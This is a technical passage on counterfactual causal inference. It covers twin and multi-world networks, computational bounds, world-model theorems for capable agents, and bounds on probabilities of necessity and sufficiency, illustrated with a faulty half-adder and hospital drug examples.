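The theorem still allows answers to particular counterfactual queries. For example, the records and the graph were enough to answer the what-if query about the hospital's untreated patients. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) concludes more generally that the distinction between graphs and equations does not match the distinction between interventional and counterfactual queries.

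Zeros and ones in the probability tables also help answer counterfactual queries. The evaluator could tell from the survival table for the two symptom groups, without the equations, that the drug would have saved an untreated patient who had the symptom and died. The table gives treated patients with the symptom a survival probability of 1, so noise cannot change their outcome.

If a variable's table contains only zeros and ones, the table already gives its equation. In Bareinboim and colleagues' example of a collapse, X is the result of a fair coin flip and Y copies X, so anyone who knows the interventional probabilities knows that Y would have been different had X been different. Ibeling and Icard note that any fully deterministic model with finitely many variables also collapses. Such models have measure zero, but that doesn't make them rare in practice, because engineers build deterministic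 systems on purpose.

In Mary's game, the table for winning given the bet and the roll contains only zeros and ones, so the only uncertainty is whether the roll would have been the same. Whether a missing arrow from the bet to the roll settles this depends on how the graph is read. In a causal Bayes net, as Bareinboim and colleagues define it, the missing arrow means that setting the bet does not change the *probabilities* of the faces, which is true of both dealers. In a diagram of the structural equations, it means that the bet does not appear in the equation for the roll. This is true only of the dealer who always uses the same hand, and only this reading gives 2/3.

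### What capable agents must have learned

The evaluator may be an AI agent, or a human who hopes to extract a world model from a capable agent. Two theorems show that certain agents must have learned a lot about how their environment works.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent that makes a single decision to maximise expected utility. The environment is a causal Bayes net with finitely many values per variable, and it includes every common cause of its variables. Their main theorem has three further conditions:

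- The decision affects the utility directly, without changing anything else in the environment that matters to the utility.
- The best policy depends on the environment's probabilities, so no single policy is best everywhere.
- The agent acts optimally after every *local intervention*, which changes a variable by a rule that depends only on its own value (fixing it or shifting it, for instance), and after every random mixture of these interventions.

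For almost all environments of this kind, the agent's policies determine the graph and the probabilities of everything that influences the utility. The proof uses mixtures of two interventions in varying proportions. Each proportion at which the agent's best decision changes gives an equation for the unknown entries in the tables. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, its policies still determine an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to the shortfall.

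The first condition excludes many cases that matter for judging a successor, such as a choice of road that affects when a van arrives. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to such cases. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* raises two other objections. One is that the theorem's agent is told which intervention has taken place, whereas real agents have to find out through their senses. One of the paper's authors replied that adapting without being told is strictly harder, so an agent that manages it must also have learned the model. The other is that the theorem concerns behaviour, so although an observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, the agent may not contain a separate world model that it consults. This limits what we can infer from the result about the agent's internal workings, but not what we can infer from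 its policies about the environment.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents whose actions do change the environment. The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, which give the chance of moving from one state to another under each action. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent must see the whole state. The agent also has to be competent at every goal made up of at most n successive sub-goals, where n is greater than 1. Competent means that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most:

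|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if a transition has probability 0.5 and an agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate, the error in the estimated probability is at most about 0.11 when the agent can handle 51 sub-goals in a row, and at most about 0.03 when it can handle 501. Richens and colleagues obtain these estimates by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, because its choice shows which goal it is more likely to achieve. By contrast, even an optimal agent need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities if it cares only about the immediate result of its next action.

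Both theorems concern interventional knowledge, and neither determines the answers to counterfactual queries. The second point is an inference from the results, not a theorem in either paper. In both settings, a policy's performance depends only on the probability tables. Two environments with the same tables but different equations therefore have the same optimal policies, so watching an optimal agent cannot reveal which equations are true.

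The coin model can be made into an environment that meets all the conditions of the 2025 theorem. Let the environment have two states, 0 and 1, and let the next state be U xor (A and R), with new noise at every step. Every transition has probability 1/2 whatever the value of r. A policy that is perfect for every goal at r = 0 is therefore also perfect at r = 1, although the question of what another action would have led to has opposite answers in the two environments.

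Consistent with this conclusion, Richens and Everitt place everything their agent's optimal policies reveal on the interventional rung, and Richens and colleagues say that simulating counterfactual histories takes "additional structural assumptions". The theorems establish the minimum an agent has learned. A capable agent might also know the right equations, perhaps from studying physics, but its success at these tasks is not evidence that it does.

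### Learned simulators

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves the corresponding result for learned world models. Its simplest example is a continuous version of the coin. The outcome under the actual action is a number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Under the alternative action, the outcome is U in one mechanism and 1 − U in the other. If the actual outcome is 0.9, the counterfactual outcome is 0.9 under the first mechanism and 0.1 under the second. Training a simulator on actual runs cannot determine which is correct, however much data there is.

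Some simulators generate outcomes by drawing random noise and transforming it. An evaluator could infer the noise behind the actual outcome and reuse it with the alternative action, but the answer would depend on which noise value under one action corresponds to which value under the other. Training on actual runs does not determine this correspondence. Someone could relabel the noise separately for each action, which would change the counterfactual answers without changing any of the simulator's predictions. Extra knowledge can supply the correspondence in several ways.

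| Extra knowledge | How to find the counterfactual outcome |
|---|---|
| The mechanism itself, or an exact simulator | Run it again with the same noise and the alternative action |
| The noise adds the same amount under every action | Add the actual run's surprise to the prediction for the alternative action |
| More noise always means a higher outcome, under every action | Keep the rank: an outcome at the 80th percentile stays at the 80th percentile |

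*Counterfactual World Models* develops the second of these methods. If μ(a) is the simulator's average prediction for the actual action a, and y is the actual outcome, the estimate for the alternative action a' is:

y + μ(a') − μ(a)

If a boat heads north while a hidden current pushes it off course, its final position shows how far the current pushed it, and the simulator predicts how much a different heading would have changed that position. The method works well when the action and the disturbance act as separate forces over a short time, because neither then changes the other's effect much. With this method, the model explained 86–96% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes in four simulated environments, up from 38–46%. The method also found an action that would have reached the goal in 35–69% of cases, compared with 14–23% for a planner that used a perfect copy of the simulator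 but not the actual outcome.

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactual world models to train agents. Like COMA, its method compares an action's result with a baseline, but this baseline predicts what would have happened under the same environmental randomness. The method can therefore separate an action's effect from luck on a particular run.

The correction fails when the disturbance changes the strength of the action. For example, a worn motor might deliver only part of each command, so the loss grows with the size of the command. Records of actual runs sometimes reveal this problem, because the spread of outcomes may differ between actions. But they can't rule it out, because the spread can be equal even when the problem is present, as it is for U and 1 − U.

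## A faulty adding circuit: known equations and twin networks

Counterfactual questions are easiest to answer about machines, because someone designed the mechanism and can supply its equations. In a digital circuit, the equations are the functions of the gates, and the only uncertainty may be whether each gate works. In *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Han, Chen and Darwiche (2022) use a small circuit called a half-adder to show how a twin network turns a counterfactual query into an ordinary probability calculation. They also prove an upper bound on the computation this requires.

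A half-adder adds two bits. Its XOR gate outputs the sum bit, which should be 1 when exactly one input is 1. Its AND gate outputs the carry bit, which should be 1 when both inputs are 1. Adding 1 and 1 should therefore give a carry of 1 and a sum of 0, which is binary for two. Suppose the successor is a control program that has replaced an older one and sets the two input bits.

### One query by hand

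Han and colleagues leave open how a faulty gate behaves. Suppose each gate is independently stuck at 0 with probability 0.01. Let A and B be the input bits, S the sum and C the carry. There are three noise terms: U determines which inputs the successor chooses, and G_S and G_C are 1 if the XOR gate and the AND gate work. The equations for the outputs are:

S = A xor B if G_S = 1; otherwise S = 0

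C = A and B if G_C = 1; otherwise C = 0

On one run, the successor set the inputs to 1 and 0, and the sum was 0. If it had set them to 0 and 1 instead, would the sum have been 1?

The sum is 1 whenever the XOR gate works, so the interventional answer is:

P(S=1 | do(A=0, B=1)) = P(G_S=1) = 0.99

But a working XOR gate outputs 1 when its inputs are 1 and 0, so this gate was stuck, and it would have output 0 for the other inputs too. The counterfactual answer is therefore:

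P(S_{A=0,B=1} = 1 | A=1, B=0, S=0) = 0

An evaluator who relied on the 0.99 might blame the successor for its choice of inputs, although no inputs could have produced a sum of 1.

Evidence of a fault does not always change the answer. Han and colleagues ask whether the half-adder would have behaved correctly with both inputs at 1, given that the inputs were 1 and 0 and both outputs were 0. The correct sum bit for two 1s is 0, which the stuck gate outputs anyway, so the result would have been correct if the AND gate works. The observed carry of 0 gives no information about whether it does, because the AND gate outputs 0 for inputs 1 and 0 even when it is faulty. The probability is therefore 0.99 with or without the evidence.

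Knowing the equations includes knowing how the gates fail. Suppose the XOR gate might instead have a dead wire that makes it read the first input as 0. This fault also explains a sum of 0 from inputs 1 and 0, but with it the gate would have output 1 for inputs 0 and 1. If the two faults are equally likely and never occur together, the counterfactual probability of a 1 rises from 0 to 1/2. Unlike the two dealers in the game of chance, the two faults give different results in experiments, so an evaluator with access to the circuit could find out which fault it has.

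If the fault is permanent, the evaluator can check the counterfactual answer by setting the inputs to 0 and 1 on the next run. But if the gate fails independently on each run with probability 0.01, the evaluator can't learn anything about the last run from the next one. The counterfactual answer is still 0, because the gate was failing on that run whatever its inputs, but the chance of a correct sum next time is back to 0.99.

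### Building the twin network

Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced the twin network in 1994. For the first query, the evaluator builds and uses it in five steps.

1. **Copy every variable that is not a noise term.** A, B, S and C describe the actual run, and their copies A', B', S' and C' describe the supposed one.
2. **Share the noise.** Each noise term keeps its arrow to the original variable and gets another to the copy. G_S, for instance, now points to both S and S'.
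3. **Cut the arrows into the supposed action.** The evaluator removes the arrows from U to A' and B', and sets A' = 0 and B' = 1. The arrows from U to A and B stay, because on the actual run the successor chose the inputs itself.
4. **Enter the evidence on the actual side.** Here A = 1, B = 0 and S = 0.
5. **Read the answer on the supposed side.** The answer is the probability that S' = 1.

The resulting graph has these arrows:

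Actual run: U → A, U → B, A → S, B → S, A → C, B → C

Supposed run: A' → S', B' → S', A' → C', B' → C'

Shared gates: G_S → S, G_S → S', G_C → C, G_C → C'

After the cut, only the gates connect the two sides. The evidence implies that G_S = 0, which implies that S' = 0. Any program that calculates conditional probabilities in a Bayes net can make this inference without a special method for counterfactuals.

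The equations must have exactly one solution for each setting of the noise, as they do whenever the graph has no loops. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) states a version of this condition for logic programs. A latch, a circuit that stores one bit, can break the condition because it feeds its outputs back into its own gates and can settle in either of two states with the same inputs.

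### Merging nodes that cannot differ

Some of the copies may be unnecessary. Suppose the evaluator asks what would have happened had the successor set the first bit to 1 and left the second bit as it was. The cut now removes only the arrow from U to A'. B' still gets its value from U by the same equation as B, so the two are always equal and one node can represent both.

Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, give a general rule for merging nodes. Two nodes are the same variable if they have the same equation and the same noise, and if each direct cause of one is either identical to the corresponding cause of the other or has the same value, whether the evaluator observed that value or set it. The merged node keeps the arrows to the children of both. Since the rule depends on a node's causes, the evaluator starts with the nodes that have no causes and works down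 the graph.

Anything the action cannot affect, such as the traffic in the van example or the patient's symptom at the hospital, therefore needs only one node. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) applies the rule to a supposed change in one input to an autonomous agent's belief update. That input does not affect the agent's memory, so only the updated belief needs a copy. If the supposed action is the same as the actual one, and the evaluator has observed it, the whole supposed run merges with the actual run and the answer is what happened.

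The rule depends on the graph and the values of the causes, not on what each gate computes. In the first query, C and C' must both be 0, because the AND gate cannot output 1 when only one input is 1. The rule still keeps them separate because their causes have different values.

Merging also prevents mistakes about which evidence matters. The usual way to find out from a graph whether two variables are independent is *d-separation*, which checks whether the known variables block every path between them. Suppose the evaluator knows the second bit, B, but not the outputs, and asks whether the actual first bit says anything about the supposed sum S'. Before merging, the graph contains this path:

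A ← U → B' → S'

Before merging, knowing B doesn't block the path from the first bit, because B isn't on that path, so the first bit appears to matter. After merging, the path runs through B, so knowing B blocks it and the evaluator can ignore the first bit.

### The cost of storing the noise

The three-step procedure used for the hospital patient gives the same answers as a twin network. It is just as easy to use for the first query, because the evaluator only has to update the probabilities of two gates, but the work grows when the evaluator knows less.

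Suppose the evaluator sees that both outputs were 0 but does not see the inputs, and that the successor chooses each of the four input pairs equally often. The evaluator wants to know whether the sum would have been 1 had the successor set the first bit to 1 and left the second as it was. In the abduction step, the evaluator has to consider every way of getting two zeros.

| Inputs | Gates that would give two zeros | Probability before | Probability after |
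|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Any | 0.25 | 0.971 |
| 1 and 0 | XOR stuck | 0.0025 | 0.010 |
| 0 and 1 | XOR stuck | 0.0025 | 0.010 |
| 1 and 1 | AND stuck | 0.0025 | 0.010 |

As in the hospital example, the evidence has made the noise terms dependent. If the inputs were 1 and 0, the XOR gate must have been stuck, but if both were 0, the chance that it was stuck is still 1%. The sum under the supposition is 1 only if the second bit was 0 and the XOR gate works, which can happen only in the top row. The probability is therefore 0.25 · 0.99 / 0.2575, or about 0.961. An evaluator who updated the two probabilities separately and multiplied them would get 0.981 · 0.971, or about 0.952.

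The three-step procedure therefore needs the joint distribution over the noise terms, and the table for that distribution doubles in size with each added gate. A standard circuit for adding two 32-bit numbers has one half-adder and 31 full adders, which contain 157 gates, so a table of their working and stuck states would have about 10^47 rows.

In a twin network, the evaluator never has to write this table down. For the question about the first bit, with B merged, the probability of the evidence together with a supposed sum of 1 is:

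P(S'=1, S=0, C=0) = Σ_{a,b} P(a, b) · P(S=0, S'=1 | a, b) · P(C=0 | a, b)

The XOR gate's noise affects only the middle factor and the AND gate's noise affects only the last, so the calculation can treat the gates separately. Only the inputs 0 and 0 contribute, giving 0.25 · 0.99 · 1 = 0.2475. Dividing by 0.2575, the probability of two zeros, gives 0.961 again.

Vlontzos, Kainz and Gilligan-Lee (2021), in *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks*, note that twin networks save further work when the evaluator estimates the answer by sampling. A twin network passes each sample of the noise through both runs at once, while the three-step procedure has to update the noise, store it and sample again. They cite a 2019 workshop paper by Graham, Lee and Perov, which found that twin networks were faster and used less memory "by orders of magnitude".

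This matters for diagnosis, where the models are much larger than a half-adder. Richens, Lee and Johri (2019), in *Counterfactual diagnosis*, use twin networks on models of hundreds of diseases, symptoms and risk factors, for which they consider abduction intractable. Their equations treat each symptom as an OR gate whose input wires fail at random, so any disease can cause the symptom but may not do so in a particular patient. One of their measures ranks a disease by the expected number of the patient's symptoms that would disappear if a doctor cured it. On 1,671 written test cases, their counterfactual method was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ranking diseases by probability in the same model and 71.4% for the average of 44 doctors. The improvement over the probability ranking came from using a different query, which the twin network made practical to compute. The OR equations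 are an assumption about how diseases work, though, whereas the functions of the gates in a circuit are known.

### What the second world costs

Han and colleagues prove that using a twin network does not make an easy problem intractable, even though it is larger and more tangled than the original network. Their proof uses *treewidth*, a measure of how interconnected a graph is.

Standard methods of calculating probabilities in a Bayes net remove the variables one at a time. The first step is to drop the direction of the arrows and link any variables that share a child. Removing a variable then means combining it with all its neighbours in one table and linking those neighbours to each other. The order of removal affects the size of the tables. The treewidth w is one less than the number of variables in the largest table under the best possible order. For n variables, the amount of computation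 is at most proportional to n · exp(w), which is linear in the number of variables but exponential in the treewidth.

Han and colleagues take any order for the original network and remove each variable's copy immediately after the variable itself. Each table then contains at most the variables it would have contained originally, plus their copies. A table of w + 1 variables becomes one of at most 2(w + 1), so the treewidth of the twin network satisfies:

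w_twin ≤ 2w + 1

With binary variables, the largest table grows from 2^(w+1) entries to at most the square of that, 2^(2w+2). If the treewidth is 10, for example, the largest table grows from 2,048 entries to at most about 4.2 million in the twin network. So if interventional queries are feasible on a fully specified model, counterfactual queries are feasible too, and they take at most roughly the square of the number of operations.

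The half-adder has a treewidth of 3, because each output has three direct causes and must share a table with all of them. Its twin network's treewidth has an upper bound of 7 but is actually 4. It falls to 3 when the evaluator fixes both supposed inputs and removes them from the graph as constants. The 32-bit adder also stays manageable if its input bits are independent, because each stage connects to the next only through the carry. Its treewidth does not grow with the length of the numbers, so its twin's doesn't either.

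Some networks reach the bound of 2w + 1. To see what is typical, Han and colleagues generated random networks of 50 to 300 variables and added noise terms to imitate structural causal models. Finding the best order is very hard, so they used a standard rule of thumb. The twin network's width was always less than twice the original's, and often much less. *Causal Modelling of Support Interventions for Student Competency Assessment* (2026) reports that the second world adds no complexity in its application, because its counterfactual queries involve only copied variables that the evaluator either observes or asks about.

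The bound is relative to the original model. If that model is too interconnected for interventional queries to be practical, the theorem does not show that counterfactual ones are. The theorem also assumes the equations are known, so it covers the computation needed to answer a query, not the difficulty of learning the mechanism.

### More than two worlds

The graph needs one world for the successor's actual choice and one for each alternative action that a question considers jointly. An evaluator can use two separate twin networks to compare the chances that each of two alternatives would have worked. But asking whether *both* would have worked on the same occasion requires three worlds in one graph, because the answer depends on the joint probability of the two outcomes.

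Han and colleagues give an example with the half-adder. The inputs are 1 and 0, and the circuit correctly outputs a sum of 1 and a carry of 0. Then someone sets both inputs to 0, and the outputs do not change. The question is what the outputs would be if both inputs were 1.

A gate stuck at 0 could not have produced the second result, so suppose each gate works with probability 0.98, is stuck at 0 with probability 0.01 and is stuck at 1 with probability 0.01. The XOR gate must be stuck at 1, because the sum of 1 on the first run rules out a gate stuck at 0 and the sum of 1 on the second run rules out a working gate. The carry of 0 shows that the AND gate is not stuck at 1, so the probability that it works is 0.98 / 0.99, or about 0.99. With both inputs at 1, the circuit would therefore almost certainly output a carry of 1 and a sum of 1, which is three in binary instead of the correct two.

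The three runs share the state of the gates but not the inputs, which someone sets afresh for each run. Han and colleagues call this kind of graph an *N-world network*. It has N copies of everything except the noise terms that all the worlds share. If the original network has treewidth w, the N-world network has treewidth at most N(w + 1) − 1, or 2w + 1 for two worlds. The largest table can grow to the Nth power of its original size, so each additional world may add a lot of computation.

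Merging sometimes removes a world. Shpitser and Pearl describe a patient who took certain doses of drugs X and D. A doctor knows how an intermediate symptom responds to that dose of D, and asks what would have happened with a different dose of X. The question involves three worlds: the actual one, one in which someone sets the dose of D, and one in which someone changes the dose of X. But the patient actually took that dose of D, so the symptom in the second world is the one the patient actually had, and two worlds are enough.

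### Ancestral Multi-world Networks

Copying the whole model for every world produces many nodes irrelevant to the question. *Counterfactual Graphical Models* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2025) introduces a smaller graph, the Ancestral Multi-world Network, for finding which counterfactual variables are independent. It includes only the variables in the question and those of their causes that still matter under the supposed actions. A variable that an action cannot affect has the same node with or without that action. The graph shows noise terms only where they link different versions of the same variable or act as a hidden common cause of two variables.

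For the question of whether the actual first bit says anything about the supposed sum, given the second bit, the full twin network has eleven nodes. The Ancestral Multi-world Network has four:

A ← U → B → S'

Knowing B blocks the only path, so the first bit is irrelevant. If the evaluator also knows the actual sum, S has to be in the graph too, together with the XOR gate's noise term, which now links two versions of the sum. This opens another path:

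A → S ← G_S → S'

S is a common effect of the first bit and the state of the gate, so once S is known, each is informative about the other. A sum of 0 proves that the gate is stuck if the inputs were 1 and 0, but proves nothing if both were 0. The successor's actual choice therefore matters again once the evaluator takes the outcome into account, as it did for the hindsight queries at the hospital.

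Correa and Bareinboim prove that d-separation on their Ancestral Multi-world Network finds every independence that the causal graph guarantees. It can miss some on an ordinary twin network, as it did with the unmerged B'. Shpitser and Pearl's earlier merged graphs may also find them all, but testing whether variables, and not just particular events, are independent could require exponentially many graphs. The size of the Ancestral Multi-world Network, and the time needed to build and check it, grow only in proportion to the number of worlds and the size of the original graph.

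Building the network requires only the causal graph, so it is useful to an evaluator who does not have the half-adder's equations. For that case, Correa and Bareinboim combine it with three rules for rewriting a counterfactual query in terms of quantities available from records or experiments. An evaluator who has the equations would still use a twin network to calculate the answer, because this network contains no probabilities.

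## The same treatment decision without its equations: identification and bounds

The hospital's evaluator needed the equations to calculate the counterfactual answer of 2.2%. With only the records and the graph, the evaluator can still find the survival rate if everyone received the drug by adjusting for the symptom. But for the patient who died without the drug, they can say only that the chance of survival with it was between 0 and 7.2%, or between 1.5% and 3.8% if they also use the symptom.

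### What it means for an answer to be identifiable

A query is *identifiable* from some data, under stated assumptions, if its answer is the same in every model that satisfies the assumptions and reproduces the data. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, use this definition to prove that some queries are not identifiable. Such a proof requires only two models with the same graph and data but different answers to the query, such as the coin models with r = 0 and r = 1.

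Whether a quantity can be identified depends on what information the evaluator has. The evaluator can identify the survival rate if everyone received the drug, 25%, from the records and the graph together. The treatment and survival records alone only narrow it to between 21.5% and 92.5%, because something unrecorded might have influenced both the successor's choices and the patients' survival.

When a query is not identifiable, the evaluator can look for *bounds*, the lowest and highest answers that the data and assumptions allow. Bounds are *sharp* if any narrower range could exclude the true answer, because each end is the answer under some model that fits the data and assumptions.

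### Counting the patients the drug could have saved

Let x mean giving the drug, x' withholding it, y survival, and y' death. The event y_x means that the patient would survive if given the drug. The evaluator wants to find P(y_x | x', y'), the probability that an untreated patient who died would have survived with the drug. Four known quantities are relevant to this probability.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
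|---|---|---|
| P(y_x) | Survival rate if everyone received the drug | 0.25 |
| P(x, y) | Share of patients who received the drug and survived | 0.215 |
| P(y) | Share of patients who survived | 0.442 |
| P(x', y') | Share of patients who went without the drug and died | 0.483 |

In a population of 10,000 patients, 2,500 would survive if everyone took the drug. Of these, 2,150 took it and survived. The other 350 must be among the untreated patients, but the evaluator can't tell which ones. The drug would have saved at most 350 of the 4,830 untreated patients who died, a fraction of 0.072. The fraction could be as low as 0, if all 350 are among the 2,270 untreated patients who survived.

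The same reasoning gives the general bounds that Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived. Let p be the share of all patients who died untreated but would have lived with the drug, and q the share who survived untreated and would also have lived with it. Then:

p + q = P(y_x) − P(x, y)

Since q lies between 0 and P(x', y), and p cannot exceed P(x', y'), dividing p by P(x', y') gives:

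max(0, [P(y_x) − P(y)] / P(x', y')) ≤ P(y_x | x', y') ≤ min(1, [P(y_x) − P(x, y)] / P(x', y'))

Tian and Pearl obtained this result by linear programming, a method for finding the largest and smallest values of a sum under constraints that are also sums. Their program has eight unknown proportions, one for each combination of the action taken, the outcome with the drug and the outcome without it. The records and the interventional survival rates fix some totals of these proportions. The program searches every set of proportions that matches those totals, so the bounds are sharp for these data.

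The evaluator can do better by also using the symptom. Kuroki and Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derive narrower bounds by using such covariates, which are other measured characteristics of the patients. At the hospital, the calculation goes as follows:

- **With the symptom:** about 71 patients died untreated. Everyone with the symptom survives on the drug, so it would have saved them all.
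- **Without the symptom:** about 4,759 patients died untreated. The drug would have left about 113 of the untreated patients in this group alive, and anywhere from none to all of these could be among the dead.

The drug would therefore have saved between 71 and 184 of the 4,830, a proportion of 0.015 to 0.038. The number calculated from the equations is 105. More records of the same kind would not narrow the range from 71 to 184, because they would still omit resistance. Within each symptom group, resistance could pair the outcomes with and without the drug in any way that preserves the survival rates.

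### Monotonicity

An evaluator can sometimes turn the bounds into a single number by assuming *monotonicity*, which means that the alternative action never makes matters worse. The equations in the van example have this property. Every van that arrived on time by the back road would also have arrived on time by the motorway, so q equals P(x', y) and the answer is the expression in the lower bound:

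P(y_x | x', y') = [P(y_x) − P(y)] / P(x', y')

If x means taking the motorway and y means arriving on time, this is (0.65 − 0.60) / 0.325, or about 0.15. The full equations gave the same result, but this calculation needs only the probability tables and one assumption. Without the assumption, the same formulas give a range of 0.15 to 0.69.

At the hospital, monotonicity would mean that no patient who survives without the drug would die with it. The formula then gives (0.25 − 0.442) / 0.483, which is negative, so the assumption must be false. If the drug never killed anyone, giving it to everyone would save at least as many people as giving it to only some. Tian and Pearl therefore propose checking that P(y_x) is at least P(y) before assuming monotonicity. At most 350 of the 2,270 untreated survivors would have lived with the drug, so it would have killed at least 1,920 of them.

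The opposite assumption, that the drug never saves anyone, would make the answer exactly 0. This is also inconsistent with the hospital's figures, because 40% of patients would survive if the drug were withheld from everyone, while 44.2% survived under the successor's choices. At least 4.2% of all patients must therefore have survived because of the drug.

Passing the test does not establish monotonicity. The van's figures pass, but so do those of the altered van model in which the motorway was quick enough on different days. That model has the same probability tables and a counterfactual answer of 0.29. An evaluator who assumes monotonicity needs a reason based on the mechanism, such as knowing that the two roads share the same bottleneck and the motorway is otherwise faster.

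### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

The hospital query is one of three that Pearl defined for an action and an outcome that each have two values. The three queries differ in which patients they concern.

| Name | Definition | Question at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of necessity (PN) | P(y'_x' \| x, y) | Would a treated patient who survived have died without the drug? |
| Probability of sufficiency (PS) | P(y_x \| x', y') | Would an untreated patient who died have survived with the drug? |
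| Probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) | P(y_x, y'_x') | Would a patient picked at random survive with the drug and die without it? |

The labels depend on what the evaluator treats as cause and effect. The PS of the drug for survival is also the PN of *withholding* the drug for death, which is the more natural description if the evaluator is considering whether to blame the successor. The three quantities are connected, because anyone whom the drug would save either took it and lived or went without it and died:

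PNS = P(x, y) · PN + P(x', y') · PS

Applying Tian and Pearl's formulas to the hospital gives the following bounds.

| | From all patients together | From each symptom group separately | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PN | 0.195 to 0.544 | 0.298 to 0.304 | 0.300 |
| PS | 0 to 0.072 | 0.015 to 0.038 | 0.022 |
| PNS | 0.042 to 0.152 | 0.071 to 0.084 | 0.075 |

The evaluator can conclude much more about the successor's successes than an average over all patients would suggest. Nearly all treated survivors had the symptom, and patients with the symptom always survive if they get the drug, so the evaluator only needs to know how many of them would have survived without it.

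Tian and Pearl's example is an invented lawsuit over a Mr A, who took a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the manufacturer argues that the drug adds very little risk. Outside the trial, half the population chose to take the drug. Of these, 2 in 1,000 died, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who avoided it.

If nobody took the drug, 14 in 1,000 people would die. People who chose not to take the drug and died already make up 14 in 1,000 of the whole population. So everyone who took the drug would have survived without it, and the probability that the drug was necessary for Mr A's death is 1. From the trial alone, we would have estimated 0.125 by dividing the excess deaths in the treated group by all deaths in that group. That calculation is valid only if nothing influences both the choice to take the drug and the outcome,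 and if the drug never prevents a death.

Without the second condition, the same calculation gives a lower bound on PN. Some courts hold a defendant responsible if exposure at least doubles the risk, and Tian and Pearl conclude that this is a cautious version of the "more probable than not" standard. If nothing influences both exposure and outcome, a relative risk above 2 guarantees a PN above one half, but the PN can still exceed one half when the relative risk is lower.

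### Why records of free choices narrow the bounds

In the lawsuit, neither the trial nor the records alone would have settled the question. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2021) gives an example in which combining the two kinds of data also separates two groups that look the same in a trial. Outside the trial, 70% of the women and 70% of the men chose the drug. The figures below are survival rates.

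| | Trial, drug | Trial, no drug | Chose the drug | Avoided the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 49% | 21% | 27% | 70% |
| Men | 49% | 21% | 70% | 70% |

On the trial results, the drug raises survival by 28 points for both sexes, and the PNS is between 0.28 and 0.49 for both. The choices narrow each range to a point:

- **Men:** 70% survived when they could choose, but only 21% would survive without the drug. At least 49% must therefore owe their lives to it. Only 49% survive with the drug at all, so the PNS is exactly 0.49. Since the average benefit is just 28 points, the drug must kill the other 21% of men.
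- **Women:** a woman whom the drug would save must have either chosen it and lived or avoided it and died. These two groups make up 27.9% of women, which equals the unrounded average benefit. The PNS is therefore 0.279, and the drug kills no women.

The numbers, like Tian and Pearl's, are contrived so that the bounds meet, which they usually would not in real data. The calculation also assumes that the trial and the records describe the same population, and that people respond to a drug the same way whether they choose it or a researcher assigns it. If the drug's effect in the trial were partly a placebo effect, we could not combine the figures this way.

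Records of what a successor chose are useful to an evaluator judging it, even if something unrecorded influenced the choices. Such an influence is a nuisance in an interventional query, where a randomised trial removes it, but in a counterfactual query it can be evidence about how the people concerned would have responded.

A counterfactual answer can also guide a future decision. Tian and Pearl's Mr B survived without taking the drug from the lawsuit and now considers taking it. His risk of dying if he takes it is the probability that someone who survived without the drug would have died with it, which is between 0.2% and 3.1%. Neither the 0.2% death rate of those who chose the drug nor the trial's 1.6% is the right figure for him. But this assumes that his susceptibility, like a permanent fault in the half-adder, has not changed since he went without the drug. Tian and Pearl consider that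 plausible for a patient's genes and much less plausible for an economy.

### Deciding which counterfactuals experiments can answer

Shpitser and Pearl give an algorithm, ID*, that takes a causal graph and a counterfactual query and either expresses the answer in terms of experiments or reports failure. A companion, IDC*, handles queries with evidence. Both assume that the evaluator has the results of every possible experiment that sets variables to fixed values. The procedure has four main steps:

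1. **Draw the worlds.** The algorithm builds a merged graph of all the worlds in the query, as for the half-adder. If the query gives two merged nodes different values, its probability is zero.
2. **Split the graph.** It groups the variables that share unobserved causes, directly or through a chain. Each group is called a *confounded component*, and the probability of the query becomes a product of one term per component, summed over any variables that the query leaves open.
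3. **Look for conflicts.** A term fails if it needs one variable to have two values at once, such as a drug that somebody both gives and withholds.
4. **Read off the experiments.** A term without a conflict describes a single experiment, so the evaluator can look up its value.

The query about a patient on two drugs, which earlier illustrated how merging removes a world, succeeds. The patient took dose x' of one drug and dose d of another, and the intermediate symptom Z had the value z. How likely would a later symptom Y have been with dose x of the first drug? The graph is:

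X → W → Y, D → Z → Y

Here W is an intermediate effect of the first drug, and an unobserved factor influences both X and Y. The algorithm treats Z as set to z, since no unobserved factor links it to Y. It then finds two components, one containing X and Y and the other containing only W. Once W has a fixed value, the dose has no further effect on Y, so the first component needs only the dose that the patient actually took. There is no conflict, and the answer is:

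P(y_x | x', z, d) = Σ_w P(y, x' | do(z, w)) · P(w | do(x)) / P(x')

Researchers could measure this with two experiments, neither of which requires a patient to take two doses at once. In one, they fix Z and W, let patients take whatever dose they would normally take, and record the dose and the later symptom. In the other, they set the dose to x and measure W.

If the first drug also affected Y directly, the component containing X and Y would need both dose x and dose x', and the algorithm would report failure. Shpitser and Pearl point out that with only two possible doses, subtraction still works on any graph, as it did for the 350 untreated patients whom the drug would have left alive. With three or more doses, subtraction gives only a total for all the patients who took some other dose.

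The smallest graph on which the algorithm fails has a single arrow, X → Y, and the query is the PNS. Its two-world graph looks like this:

x → Y_x ← U → Y_x' ← x'

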